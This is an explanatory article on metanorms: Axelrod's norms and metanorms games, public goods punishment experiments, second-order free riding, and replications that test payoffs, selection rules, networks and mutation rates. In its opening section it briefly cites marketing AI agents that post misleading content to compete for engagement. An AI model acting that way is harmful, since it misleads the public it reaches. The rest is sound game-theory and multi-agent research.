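# Metanorms in multi-agent learning: can punishing violations as they occur sustain cooperation?

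## What is a metanorm, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A metanorm is a norm about enforcing other norms. In a group with a metanorm, members punish anyone who breaks a norm and anyone who sees the violation but lets it pass. The political scientist Robert Axelrod introduced the idea in 1986 to help explain how groups without police or courts get their members to follow norms. Computer scientists later applied it to networks of programs that have no central authority, and *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems* re-examines Axelrod's model for such systems. How to sustain norms without a central authority has become a more practical question now that companies put AI agents, programs that pursue goals with little supervision, into environments they share with other agents. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, give the example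 of marketing agents that post misleading content because they compete for engagement on social media.

Most of the research uses simple games. An "agent" in these games is anything that chooses actions and receives payoffs, whether a person in a laboratory, a simulated player or a trained neural network.

### A public good in numbers

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by defecting (refusing to cooperate) but all do better if all cooperate. The usual laboratory version is the public goods game. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, ran it with groups of four people. Each person received 20 tokens per round and could keep them or put any number of them into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, whoever had put it there. So a player's payoff for the round was

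payoff = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions.

Each token contributed to the project returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the contributor. A player is therefore 0.6 tokens better off keeping a token, whatever the other three do.

If all four players contribute everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player earns 32. If nobody contributes, each keeps 20. If A keeps everything while B, C and D contribute in full, the project holds 60 tokens and pays each player 24, so A ends with 44, including the 20 A kept. A gains 12 tokens by defecting, and each of the others loses 8. But B, C and D have the same incentive to defect, and if they all do, everyone ends with 20. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes between these two outcomes: one where some members produce the good and others enjoy it for free, and one where nobody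 produces it, so nobody can free-ride.

### Why each agent would rather leave punishment to others

Fehr and Gächter then added a second stage in which players, after seeing the contributions, could assign punishment points to one another. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings from the round. The punisher paid 1 token for one point, 4 for three, and 30 for ten. This is first-order punishment, in which an agent pays a cost to impose a loss on another agent that committed a violation. Models usually make the loss larger than the cost. *Internal vs. External* (2026) gives the canonical case as paying 1 token to remove 3, and in the model of *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) the fine need only exceed what the punisher pays.

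Suppose only B punishes A. Two points would leave A with 35.2 tokens, still more than the 32 that A would have earned by contributing. Three points cost B 4 tokens and leave A with 30.8, so free riding no longer pays. In the last row of the table, B also punishes C and D for not punishing A.

| What happens in the round | A | B | C and D, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute | 32 | 32 | 32 |
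| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A keeps everything, nobody punishes | 44 | 24 | 24 |
| A keeps everything, B punishes A | 30.8 | 20 | 24 |
| A keeps everything, B punishes A, C and D | 30.8 | 12 | 16.8 |

Punishing A gains B nothing within the round, because the contributions are already in. B can benefit only if A behaves differently afterwards. Suppose A responds by contributing everything in the next round. Over the two rounds, B earns 20 + 32 = 52 tokens, while C and D earn 24 + 32 = 56 each. If nobody had punished A and A had kept free riding, B, C and D would each have earned 48. So B earns more by punishing A than if nobody does, but would earn even more if C punished A instead. C and D face the same choice, and if each waits for another to act, A goes on free riding.

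This is second-order free riding, which means benefiting from the cooperation that punishment secures while leaving others to pay for the punishment. The problem gets worse when groups change. If B punishes A and A then meets three strangers in the next round, the strangers benefit from A's reform, while B has lost 4 tokens and gained nothing.

People punish anyway, which Fehr and Gächter attribute to anger at free riders. In their sessions without punishment, between 53 and 75 percent of subjects contributed nothing in the final period. With punishment, groups sustained average contributions of between 50 and 95 percent of the endowment, and contributions rose even when the experimenters reshuffled the groups every round. However, Sigmund (2007) notes in *Punish or perish?*, a review of such experiments, that punishment often lowers average income because of its costs to both sides.

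Second-order free riding is therefore a prediction about agents that maximise their own payoffs, and it describes angry students in a laboratory rather poorly. It is the natural starting point for artificial agents, because a program trained only on its own payoffs has no equivalent of anger unless a designer adds one.

### Punishing the bystander

Axelrod defines a norm as behaviour that most agents follow and whose violators are often punished when others see them. A violation is an act that breaks a norm, usually a defection in these games. Under Axelrod's definition, a norm exists only if it is enforced. If B, C and D all stop punishing, contributing is no longer a norm among them, even if they keep contributing for a while out of habit.

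Metapunishment means paying a cost to impose a loss on an agent that saw a violation and did not punish it. It upholds the metanorm, which is the norm that violations must be punished. In the example, suppose B assigns three points each to C and D for not punishing A. C and D each fall from 24 to 16.8 tokens, which is less than the 20 they would have kept by paying to punish A themselves.

B spends 4 tokens to punish A and 4 more to punish each bystander, and finishes with 12, the lowest payoff in the group. Metapunishment is cheap only when the others believe the threat. If C and D expect to be punished for standing by, they join in against A, and one point from each of the three still reduces A to 30.8 tokens and leaves B, C and D with 23 each.

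The threat also works only if somebody can see who did not punish. Fehr and Gächter told each subject how much punishment he or she had received in total, but not what other individuals had spent on punishment. Subjects therefore could not identify who had failed to punish, so the cooperation in that experiment is evidence for first-order punishment but not for a metanorm.

B had no more reason to give up reward to punish C and D than C and D had to punish A. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, call this a key limitation of metanorms, because punishing second-order free riders may simply create third-order ones, and so on. In Sigmund's evolutionary version, defectors do badly and disappear from a population made up mostly of punishers. Agents that contribute but never punish then do just as well as the punishers,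 and slightly better whenever an occasional defector appears, so they spread until too few punishers remain to hold defectors off. Adding agents that punish the non-punishers moves the problem up a level. When enforcement works well, violations are rare, so agents that neglect to enforce are seldom exposed and can spread unnoticed.

It is unclear whether people actually punish bystanders who fail to punish violations. Sigmund reported in 2007 that experiments had failed to find such punishment. Mathew (2017), in *How the Second-Order Free Rider Problem Is Solved in a Small-Scale Society*, studied the Turkana of Kenya, among whom informal sanctions by peers sustain participation in dangerous warfare with other ethnic groups. When asked about invented cases, Turkana subjects expressed punitive feelings towards people who failed to sanction and towards people who sanctioned irresponsibly. This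 is decent evidence that a metanorm exists in one society without central enforcement, but weaker evidence that people make sacrifices to uphold it, because subjects gave up nothing by expressing punitive feelings about an invented case.

### What "punish violations as they occur" can mean

The proposal that agents should punish violations as they occur, instead of following a fixed norm, can be read as at least three claims, which need different evidence.

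The most modest is that agents respond to each violation with first-order punishment. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026) describes learning agents that do this. When an agent sees another defect, it may give up some of its own reward to impose a loss on the defector. The size of the loss depends on how serious the defection was, and the probability of punishing depends on whether earlier punishments reduced that agent's defections. Punishing violators in this way deals with A but not with C or D.

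Under Axelrod's metanorm, agents punish those who let violations pass as well as those who commit them. In his simulations, this sustained cooperation where first-order punishment alone had failed. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (Warnakulasuriya et al., 2025) describes the principle as treating a failure to punish as itself a defection against the community. The designer still fixes the content of the underlying norm by writing it into the agents or their environment. In Axelrod's simulations, the game's rules already define defection as wrong, and the agents adapt only how often they defect and how readily they punish.

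The strongest reading of "instead of a fixed norm" is that agents are generally disposed to punish whatever their group treats as a violation, with no particular norm written in. Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, built agents along these lines, which infer what the group disapproves of from public sanctions, meaning punishments that every agent can observe. No act in their simulated world has "any objective normative status"; an act counts as a transgression when the group has sanctioned similar acts before. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) also treats the signs of disapproval as conventional, so whether a remark or gesture counts as a sanction depends on the community and the context.

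Vinitsky and colleagues do not fix the norm in advance, but they do stipulate which events count as sanctions, make that common knowledge among the agents, and give each agent a small internal reward for punishing in line with the group. That reward stands in for both anger and metapunishment, because agents punish when it is rewarding in itself and others need not penalise them for abstaining. A system can therefore learn what to punish without punishing bystanders who fail to enforce the norm, and vice versa.

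Dasgupta and Musolesi similarly distinguish two kinds of decentralised enforcement. In a top-down order, a central institution makes the laws and individuals enforce them voluntarily. In a bottom-up order, the population develops both its own norms and its own sanctions. Only a bottom-up order tests the strongest reading. If a group reliably punishes every breach of a designer's rule, it has solved an enforcement problem, but that is no evidence that it could have found the rule itself.

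### Evolution and learning as models of adaptation

Researchers let agents adapt in two main ways, and the choice affects how second-order free riding works. In an evolutionary simulation, each agent carries a strategy, and strategies that earn more than others leave more copies in the next generation, usually with some random mutation. One can read the copying as inheritance or as imitation of successful neighbours. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, point out that imitation requires agents to see one another's strategies and payoffs, which is often unrealistic. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and adjusts to the rewards it receives itself. A common method, Q-learning, keeps a running score for each action in each situation and updates it after every step:

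new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (reward + γ × best score available in the next situation).

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share an environment and each adapts to its own rewards.

The two-round example shows why the difference matters. Evolution compares agents with each other, so C's strategy, which earned 56 tokens, gains on B's, which earned 52, even though B's punishment left B, C and D all better off. A reinforcement learner in B's place compares its own actions. If C and D never punish, it earns 52 by punishing and 48 by abstaining. It can learn to punish if it tries punishing often enough to discover the benefit and if γ is above one half, because punishing costs 4 tokens now and gains 8 a round later. If C already punishes, the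 same learner earns 56 by abstaining and learns to leave punishment to C. Learning from one's own rewards therefore reduces second-order free riding in some groups but does not eliminate it.

Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table of scores with a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights in small steps. The agent often has to learn from raw images how to carry out a punishment. According to *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), whether an agent punishes in this setting depends on the reward for punishing, what else it could do with the time, and how skilled it is at carrying out the punishment. An agent that lets a violation pass may be free riding on other enforcers, or it may not have learned how to punish.

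## How does Axelrod's metanorms game work, and what did it show?

Axelrod began with the two-person Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player can answer a defection by defecting in return. In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (2006), a commentary on his 1986 article of the same name, Axelrod recalled that the simplest extension to many players would not sustain cooperation unless something else restrained free riders. In a group of twenty, a player who stops cooperating in protest hurts eighteen others along with the culprit. Axelrod therefore let players punish only the culprit. In his norms game, agents can punish only defectors, while in his metanorms game they can also punish agents who see a defection and don't punish it.

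### The rules of the norms game

Twenty simulated agents play, and each has two traits. An agent's boldness is the highest risk of being seen at which it will still defect. Its vengefulness is the probability that it punishes a defection it has seen.

In each round, every agent gets one chance to defect. Before deciding, it learns the visibility S, the probability that any given agent will see the defection. The program draws a new S uniformly between 0 and 1 for each chance. The agent defects if S is below its boldness, so an agent with boldness 2/7 defects whenever S is under about 0.29. Each of the other 19 agents sees the defection with probability S, and each one that sees it punishes with a probability equal to its vengefulness.

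An agent that cooperates changes nobody's score. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt both games from Axelrod's description and listed his payoffs:

| Event | Who is affected | Points |
|---|---|---|
| An agent defects | The defector | +3 |
| | Each of the other 19 agents | −1 |
| An agent punishes a defector | The defector | −9 |
| | The punisher | −2 |
| An agent punishes a bystander (metanorms game only) | The bystander | −9 |
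| | The metapunisher | −2 |

When an agent defects, it gains 3 points and each of the other 19 loses 1. Each agent has four chances to defect per generation, one in each round, before the program compares scores. If all twenty defected every time and nobody punished, each would gain 12 points from its own defections and lose 76 from everyone else's, for a score of −64. If nobody defected, everyone would score 0.

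Axelrod illustrated the scoring with an agent called Lee, whose boldness was 2/7 and vengefulness 4/7. In one generation Lee defected once, gaining 3 points, and one agent saw this and punished it, which cost Lee 9. The other agents defected 36 times out of a possible 76, costing Lee a point each time. Lee punished nine of those defections at 2 points each. Lee's score was

3 − 9 − 36 − 18 = −60.

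Lee had no control over the 36 points lost to other agents' defections, but lost a net 6 points by defecting and 18 by punishing. Lee's punishments took 81 points from the defectors, which averages only about 4 points across the other 19 agents, compared with the 18 Lee lost. Punishing therefore left Lee further behind the average, and an agent's distance from the average determines whether its strategy survives.

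### From one generation to the next

At the end of each generation, agents that scored at least one standard deviation above the average leave two offspring, those at least one standard deviation below it leave none, and all others leave one. Offspring inherit their parent's traits, and all scores return to zero. Axelrod kept the population at 20 but did not specify how. Galan and Izquierdo did it by deleting or duplicating agents at random.

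Axelrod stored each of an agent's two traits as three binary digits, which gives eight evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. An agent can therefore have any of 64 strategies (Galán, Łatek and Mussavi Rizi, 2011, *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks*). Each time the program copies an agent, every digit has a 1 percent chance of flipping. The twenty agents carry 120 digits in total, so on average slightly more than one digit changes per generation.

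Some of these mutations are large. In ordinary binary coding, flipping the first digit changes a trait by 4/7, so an agent that never defects can have an offspring that defects at more than half of its chances. Some agent's boldness changes by this much, up or down, about once every five generations.

### Five runs with three kinds of outcome

Axelrod ran the norms game five times, for 100 generations each, starting from random traits. One run ended with moderate vengefulness and almost no boldness, which he interpreted as a partly established norm against defection. Two ended with little boldness and little vengefulness. The norm collapsed in the other two, which ended with high boldness and almost no vengefulness.

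Axelrod concluded that the norm would eventually collapse, although his five runs ended in three different ways. He explained that boldness falls first, vengefulness then declines because agents lose points by punishing and get no direct return, and boldness rises again once few agents punish. The payoffs explain this order.

At the start, both traits average one half. An agent with maximum boldness defects four times and gains 12 points. On average, between nine and ten agents see each defection and about half punish it, so the agent can expect to lose 171 points over the generation. It ends up 159 points worse off than if it had never defected. Sobkowicz (2003), in *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies*, attributes this severity to the rule that anyone can punish anyone, which lets individual punishments add up until they easily outweigh the temptation to defect.

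Selection pressure is much weaker against vengefulness than against boldness, so bold agents disappear quickly and vengeful ones slowly. In the same starting population, an agent that punishes every defection it sees will see about 14 and lose about 27 points by punishing them. As boldness falls, there are fewer defections to punish, so vengeful agents lose even less, but punishing never gains them any points.

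The return of boldness depends on how far vengefulness has fallen. Suppose an agent defects at visibility S when the others' average vengefulness is V. It gains 3 points and can expect 19SV punishments of 9 points each, a loss of 171SV. Each of the others loses 1 point and spends 2SV on punishment on average. The defector's lead over the others is therefore

(3 − 171SV) − (−1 − 2SV) = 4 − 169SV.

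An agent gains by defecting whenever S is below 4/(169V), where V is average vengefulness. That limit is about 5 percent when average vengefulness is one half, 17 percent when it is one seventh, and 47 percent when it is one twentieth. If average vengefulness falls below 4/169, or about 2.4 percent, an agent gains by defecting even if everybody is certain to see it. This happens, for example, when only three of the other 19 agents have any vengefulness, each at the lowest nonzero value, 1/7.

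In *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model*, Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2010) ran the norms game ten times and tracked agents' boldness and vengefulness. One run ended with high vengefulness and low boldness, two ended in collapse, and seven ended with both traits low. Typically in those seven, boldness fell early and both traits then settled at low values. One of the collapsed runs began the same way, but around the 60th generation a mutation made one agent very bold when hardly any agents were still punishing. That agent outscored the rest, its offspring spread, and average boldness rose to 1 and stayed there.

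A population with little boldness and little vengefulness is usually one that has not yet produced a successful bold mutant. Mahmoud and colleagues explain that in the run that kept its vengefulness, only vengeful agents were left by the time the bold ones disappeared, so there were no peaceful non-punishers to take over. Axelrod's three outcomes are therefore best understood as different points in one process, which he stopped at generation 100. When Mahmoud and colleagues let ten runs continue for a million generations, the norm collapsed in all of them.

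A collapsed population does not recover easily. If one fully vengeful agent appears among 19 that always defect and never punish, it sees about 38 defections in a generation and loses 76 points by punishing them. The others lose only 18 points each on average from being punished, so the vengeful agent falls well behind and is unlikely to leave offspring.

### Adding punishment for bystanders

The metanorms game keeps all these rules and adds a third decision. If a bystander sees a defection and does not punish it, each of the 18 agents other than the defector and the bystander notices this with probability S, the same probability that applied to the original defection. An agent that notices metapunishes, or punishes the bystander, with a probability equal to its vengefulness. The payoffs match those for ordinary punishment, so the bystander loses 9 points and the metapunisher loses 2.

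An agent that sees a defection and doesn't punish it can expect to lose 162SV points to metapunishment, where S is the defection's visibility and V is the population's average vengefulness. Punishing the defection would lose it only 2. For example, if S is 0.2 and V is 0.5, about four agents see the defection. If one of them lets it pass, between three and four others can be expected to notice, and about half of those will metapunish. The bystander then loses about 16 points on average.

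Vengeful agents also lose more points by punishing in the metanorms game, because they punish bystanders as well as defectors. In a population with random starting traits, an agent with maximum vengefulness can expect to lose about 27 points per generation by punishing defectors and 130 by metapunishing bystanders. An agent that never punishes avoids these losses but can expect to lose about 586 points to metapunishers. This leaves it more than 400 points worse off than the vengeful agent, whereas in the norms game it would have been 27 points better off.

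Axelrod again ran five simulations of 100 generations. The norm became established in all five, with high vengefulness and very low boldness. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the experiment and got similar results. In their runs, selection eliminated agents with low vengefulness from the start, whereas in the norms game such agents had usually taken over.

Axelrod noted that this result requires vengefulness to start high enough, because metapunishment deters bystanders only if enough agents are already willing to carry it out. With boldness spread randomly, as in his runs, the advantage of being vengeful disappears if average vengefulness starts somewhere below one fifth.

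Metapunishment helps a group that already has many punishers to keep them, but it makes it harder for a lone punisher to start a norm in a population that has already collapsed. One fully vengeful agent among 19 that always defect and never punish would have to punish both the defectors and everyone it catches ignoring them. It would lose about 988 points in a generation, compared with 76 in the norms game, while each of the others would lose about 234 points from its punishments. A designer who relied on metapunishment would therefore have to supply the initial vengefulness.

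The result also depends on Axelrod's assumption that one trait governs both punishment and metapunishment. Nobody penalises an agent for failing to metapunish, so an agent that could punish defectors but ignore bystanders would avoid most of the points lost through enforcement.

### How far the original runs can be trusted

In a 1998 review of *The Complexity of Cooperation*, the book in which Axelrod reprinted the study, the game theorist Ken Binmore called the simulation data "woefully inadequate" for conclusions about how norms evolve. Binmore had studied a simple bargaining game, which he also regarded as a simplified norms game, and found that small disturbances could redirect its evolution or slow it enormously. He and his colleagues ran half a million simulations of the full bargaining game before drawing conclusions. He also objected that Axelrod had run simulations without first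 working out what theory could establish about the game.

The complaint about the number of runs is fair. Even if metanorms established the norm in only 55 percent of 100-generation runs, five runs in a row would all succeed about one time in twenty. Galan and Izquierdo later ran the metanorms game 1,000 times and found that the norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, so the small sample had not misled Axelrod. The length of the runs mattered much more, because the norm usually collapsed over hundreds of thousands of generations. They add that nobody in 1986 had the computing power for such a test.

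The original experiment is therefore good evidence only that, under Axelrod's payoffs and starting from a fairly vengeful population, punishing bystanders who don't punish defectors stops the early decline in vengefulness that undermines first-order punishment.

### What the agents could and could not learn

Axelrod's program defines what counts as defection, so none of the 64 strategies punishes an agent for cooperating, and a population cannot come to treat any act other than defection as wrong. This was still true when he later split the agents into two groups of unequal power.

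The game therefore tests whether selection can sustain a metanorm. It provides no evidence on whether agents with a general tendency to punish could do without a norm supplied by the designer.

In *Generalising Axelrod's Metanorms Game through the use of explicit domain-specific norms*, Sengupta, Cranefield and Pitt describe Axelrod's norms as implicit in the code and write them out as three rules: members must never defect, anyone who sees a defection must punish it, and anyone who sees a failure to punish must metapunish. Before acting, each agent checks whether either of its two options would break a rule. If only one would, the agent's boldness or vengefulness determines whether it chooses that option. In 100 runs of 100 generations, boldness always ended low, but vengefulness ranged from average to high. They suggest that this may be because their software made each agent punish either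 all the violators it had seen in a round or none of them.

Sengupta and colleagues then gave agents the boldness and vengefulness that had evolved in one of these runs and placed them in a different dilemma. People can live on a plateau or on a river plain that sometimes floods, and the government taxes plateau dwellers to compensate flood victims. The agents could apply their existing traits without evolving again, but only because the researchers had written a new norm against living on the plain and a metanorm requiring plateau dwellers to punish anyone who did.

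## Does the norm survive longer runs and different assumptions?

The norm against defection was in place after 100 generations in all five of Axelrod's metanorms runs and in almost all of Galan and Izquierdo's 1,000 runs. But when Galan and Izquierdo let their runs continue for up to a million generations, most populations lost the norm. Mahmoud and colleagues put the share that ended in collapse at nearly 70 percent.

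Galán and colleagues later defined a norm as established when a population's average boldness is at most 1/7 and its average vengefulness is at least 6/7. They defined it as collapsed when average boldness is at least 6/7 and average vengefulness is at most 1/7. In their simulations, populations spent very little time outside these two states.

Mutation can in principle turn any set of twenty strategies into any other in a single generation, so a population can always leave a collapse or an established norm, although this may take a very long time. *Axelrod's metanorms models*, a short mathematical note on the simulation, points out that, as a result, the share of time a population spends in each state over a long enough run does not depend on its starting traits. The favourable start that Axelrod thought necessary therefore matters only in the short run, so the figure of 70 percent is a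 rough estimate of how much time a population spends in collapse.

### Where boldness settles

To explain the collapse, Galan and Izquierdo looked for populations in which any single agent with different traits would score less than the rest. If traits could take any value between 0 and 1, the metanorms game would have two such populations. One is complete collapse, where every agent has boldness of 1 and vengefulness of 0. In the other, every agent has vengefulness of 1 and boldness of 4/169, or about 0.024.

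The fraction 4/169 comes from the defector's expected lead over the other agents, which is 4 − 169SV points at visibility S and average vengefulness V. If everyone is fully vengeful (V = 1), the lead is positive only when S is below 4/169. An agent with boldness below 4/169 passes up some defections that would have put it ahead, while one with boldness above 4/169 commits some that leave it behind. Metapunishment doesn't affect the calculation because fully vengeful agents punish every violation they see.

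An agent that cared only about its own score would weigh the 3 points it gains from defecting against the 171S points it can expect to lose to punishers. It would stop defecting once S reached 3/171, or about 1.8 percent. Galan and Izquierdo therefore note that the established norm is not a Nash equilibrium, a state where no agent could raise its score by changing only its own strategy. The norm's stability depends on selection by relative score.

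At a boldness of 4/169, twenty agents take about two of their 80 combined chances to defect in each generation. Most of these defections have no witnesses, so the agents together see a violation less than once every two generations.

### How enforcement stops paying

Agents lose 2 points by punishing a violator and can expect to lose 162SV points to metapunishers by sparing one. They therefore lose less by sparing the violator when SV is below about 0.012. Even if everyone is fully vengeful (V = 1), this is true of any violation whose visibility (S) is under 1.2 percent, because an agent who sees the violation is unlikely to be seen ignoring it.

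The established norm sits close to this limit. At a boldness of 4/169, the violations that agents see have an average visibility of about 1.6 percent, and an agent that spares a violator can expect to lose 2.6 points, compared with 2 points for punishing. Selection favours punishing slightly more than these figures suggest, since punishment also lowers the violator's score. But the metanorm can fail if compliance with the underlying norm rises too far. If boldness drops to 1 percent, the expected loss from sparing a violator falls to 1.1 points, and forgiving agents do better than vengeful ones. As forgiving agents spread, V falls, which makes forgiveness even safer. Eventually so few agents punish that bold agents do better again, and the norm collapses.

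In the actual program, boldness can fall to zero. Traits come in steps of one seventh, so no agent can have a boldness of 2.4 percent, and the nearest values are 0 and 1/7, or about 14 percent. Among fully vengeful agents, one with a boldness of 1/7 scores on average 4.6 points less than the others in a generation. Selection therefore tends to leave a population in which nobody defects.

When nobody defects, every agent scores 0, whether it is vengeful or not. Vengefulness can then drift randomly, because some strategies leave more copies than others by chance. Galan and Izquierdo found that vengefulness could drift so low during these periods that, when defections returned, selection pushed the population towards a collapse of the norm.

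If all the agents are equally vengeful, a mutant that defects at every chance outscores them once their vengefulness falls below about one seventh. In the norms game, which has no metapunishment, the threshold would be about one twentieth. Metapunishment raises the threshold because bystanders lose points by punishing one another for ignoring a defection that has already put the defector ahead. A metanorm too weak to deter a bold agent can therefore still help that agent outscore the others.

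### Changing the payoffs

The sanctions in Axelrod's game are extreme. An agent can gain at most 3 points by defecting in a round, but can lose up to 171 to punishers. An agent that sees every defection and punishes none can lose up to 3,078 points to metapunishers in the same round, because 18 agents can each punish it for ignoring each of 19 defectors. Galan and Izquierdo thought milder metapunishment would be more realistic. They cite Yamagishi and Takahashi's observation that people may grumble at someone who arrives late for a meeting, but seldom grumble at colleagues for failing to complain.

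They divided both metapunishment payoffs by ten, so that a metapunisher lost 0.2 points and its target lost 0.9. The established norm was then no longer a stable state, and in 1,000 runs it collapsed quickly and did not recover.

Mahmoud and colleagues argue that this result was inevitable, because an agent now loses 2 points by punishing a violator and only 0.9 when someone catches it failing to punish. They overlook that several agents can metapunish the same bystander. If visibility and vengefulness are both one half, four or five agents do so on average, and the bystander loses about 4 points, still twice what it would lose by punishing. The milder sanction can work while violations are common and easy to see, but it stops working as boldness falls. Mahmoud and colleagues are right, though, that a single set of reduced payoffs is a weak test. They suggest widening the gap between what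 the punisher loses and what the target loses, which might also help a collapsed population recover.

Galan and Izquierdo also found that raising the reward for defecting from 3 points to 10 made the norm more secure. The norm was in place in almost all of the 1,000 runs, each lasting 200,000 generations. Reducing the punishment for defection had a similar effect.

This follows from the calculation above. With a temptation of 10, a defector's lead is 11 − 169S, so boldness settles at 11/169, or about 6.5 percent. Agents now defect about five times per generation instead of twice. These defections are also easier to see, so sightings rise more than sevenfold. An agent that spares a violator can expect to lose about 7 points, well over the 2 points it would lose by punishing.

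| Payoffs | Boldness at which defecting breaks even, if everyone is fully vengeful | Expected loss from sparing a violator that one has seen | Result in long runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's | 2.4% | 2.6 points | The norm usually collapses, but slowly |
| Metapunishment payoffs divided by ten | 2.4% | 0.26 points | The norm collapses quickly |
| Temptation of 10 | 6.5% | 7.0 points | The norm is almost always in place |

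The one-seventh steps reinforce the effect. With a temptation of 10, an agent with a boldness of 1/7 falls only about 0.6 points behind fully vengeful non-defectors in a generation, compared with 4.6 under Axelrod's payoffs. Such agents can therefore survive for a while, and their defections mean that selection continues to favor high vengefulness.

If occasional violations preserve enforcement, adding violators on purpose should help too. Yamamoto, Okada and Ogawa (2012), in *Effect of defectors for cooperation*, tested this in a metanorms game with 100 agents, each linked to 20 others on average. After each generation, newcomers replaced the lowest-scoring agents. A "good" newcomer never defected, a "bad" one always defected, and neither kind punished anyone. With one newcomer per generation, cooperation failed if the newcomer was always good and reached a high level if it was always bad.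 With four newcomers, at least two had to be bad to sustain cooperation, and two worked better than three or four.

Average vengefulness stayed high in the populations that cooperated, which fits Galan and Izquierdo's explanation. But the experiment puts strict admission at a disadvantage. Its "good" newcomers are second-order free riders, so admitting only them steadily adds agents that never enforce the norm. Yamamoto and colleagues did not test newcomers who both cooperated and punished. Yamamoto and Okada (2016), in *How to keep punishment to maintain cooperation*, call the deliberate introduction of a few defectors a "social vaccine" and support the idea with mathematical analysis and simulations.

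For a designer, this remedy has a price, since the group must tolerate some real violations to keep its members willing to punish.

### Changing how agents reproduce

Axelrod wanted successful strategies to spread, but many procedures would achieve that. Galan and Izquierdo tried three besides his own, keeping his payoffs:

- In a random tournament, the program picks two agents at random and copies the one with the higher score, repeating this until it has twenty offspring.
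- With a roulette wheel, an agent's chance of reproducing is proportional to its lead over the lowest scorer.
- Under average selection, agents that score at or above the average leave two offspring and the rest leave none, after which the program adds or deletes agents at random to restore the population to twenty.

The results differed substantially, both early and late in the runs. With the random tournament, the norm soon collapsed and almost always stayed collapsed. Galan and Izquierdo attribute the differences to chance in the copying process. When all scores are equal, a tournament selects parents at random, and each agent has about a 36 percent chance of leaving no offspring. The more a procedure randomly changes the population while nobody is defecting, the further vengefulness can drift before the next defection.

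Even the version that Galan and Izquierdo used to reproduce Axelrod's results contains a lottery of this kind. Axelrod's rule gives two offspring to agents at least one standard deviation above the average score and none to agents at least one standard deviation below it. If everyone scores 0, the standard deviation is also 0, and every agent meets both conditions. Galan and Izquierdo gave each agent two offspring and then deleted half of the forty at random, so an agent has about a 24 percent chance of leaving no offspring in any generation without violations. They warned in a footnote that treating ties differently could change the long-run results significantly.

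Mahmoud and colleagues gave each tied agent exactly one offspring, kept the rest of the procedure the same, and again ran the game 1,000 times for a million generations. Only 128 runs, or 13 percent, ended in collapse.

They describe one episode of this drift under the other rule. All 20 agents had zero boldness. Eleven had vengefulness of 1, four had about 0.8 and five had 0, for an average of 0.71. One generation later the average was 0.55, only because the random deletions had removed more of the vengeful agents. Drift can also raise vengefulness, but over hundreds of thousands of generations a long enough run of such losses becomes likely.

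Mahmoud and colleagues' treatment of ties is closer to what Axelrod intended, since he gave extra offspring to agents that had done better than others, and tied agents have not. But it is still a substantive assumption, because it means that willingness to punish changes only through mutation while nobody has occasion to punish. In Galan and Izquierdo's version, it can drift. Which is more realistic depends on the agents. A program that nobody retrains keeps its dispositions indefinitely, while a group whose members come and go may gradually fill with people who have never had to enforce anything.

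Mutation explains how 128 populations could collapse without random selection among tied agents. A mutation that lowers one agent's vengefulness does not harm that agent while nobody defects. Suppose another agent then becomes slightly bolder and defects when each other agent has a 5 percent chance of seeing it. The chance that at least one of the other 19 agents sees the defection is about 62 percent, but the chance that the lenient agent sees it and that somebody else would notice if it failed to punish is only about 3 percent. Selection therefore removes the bold agent much more often than the lenient one. Lenient mutants can accumulate until a very bold agent appears and meets little punishment.

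The network connecting the agents also affects whether the norm survives. Galán and colleagues placed 50 agents on about 6,000 different networks, kept Axelrod's payoffs and mutation rate, and ran the game for 50,000 generations. A defection still harmed everyone, but agents could punish only those they had links to, and a metapunisher needed links to both the violator and the bystander. The norm was established 95 percent of the time in one example network, but in another it had collapsed 95 percent of the time.

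Much of the difference came from how many of an agent's neighbours were also linked to each other. For a given number of links per agent, populations with more of these triangles of linked agents spent more time with the norm in place, because more agents could catch a bystander who let a violation pass. More links without more triangles made an established norm less likely, presumably because agents had more violators to punish but no more witnesses who could hold them to it.

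### Changing the mutation rate

Galan and Izquierdo cut Axelrod's mutation rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, so a mutation occurred about once every eight generations. They found that the norm collapsed much sooner at the lower rate and that the collapse lasted longer. From these results, Mahmoud and colleagues estimate that populations approached collapse in about 25,000 generations instead of 300,000.

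The norm is less stable when mutations are rarer. Galan and Izquierdo argue that frequent mutations keep producing bold agents, whose defections let selection restore vengefulness before it has drifted far. When mutations are rare, periods with few defections last longer, so vengefulness can drift further.

That explanation must be incomplete, because the relationship reverses at still lower rates. Mahmoud and colleagues varied the mutation rate using their own treatment of ties. At 0.001, 20 of 50 runs ended in collapse after 400,000 generations, and at 0.0001 none did. *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems*, the longer 2015 version of the study, reports larger repeats of both tests, with the same proportions. All the runs in the table below lasted a million generations.

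| Mutation rate | Average number of digits changed per generation | Runs | Share ending in collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2 | 1,000 | 13% |
| 0.005 | 0.6 | 10 | about 80% |
| 0.001 | 0.12 | 1,000 | 40% |
| 0.0001 | 0.012 | 1,000 | 0% |

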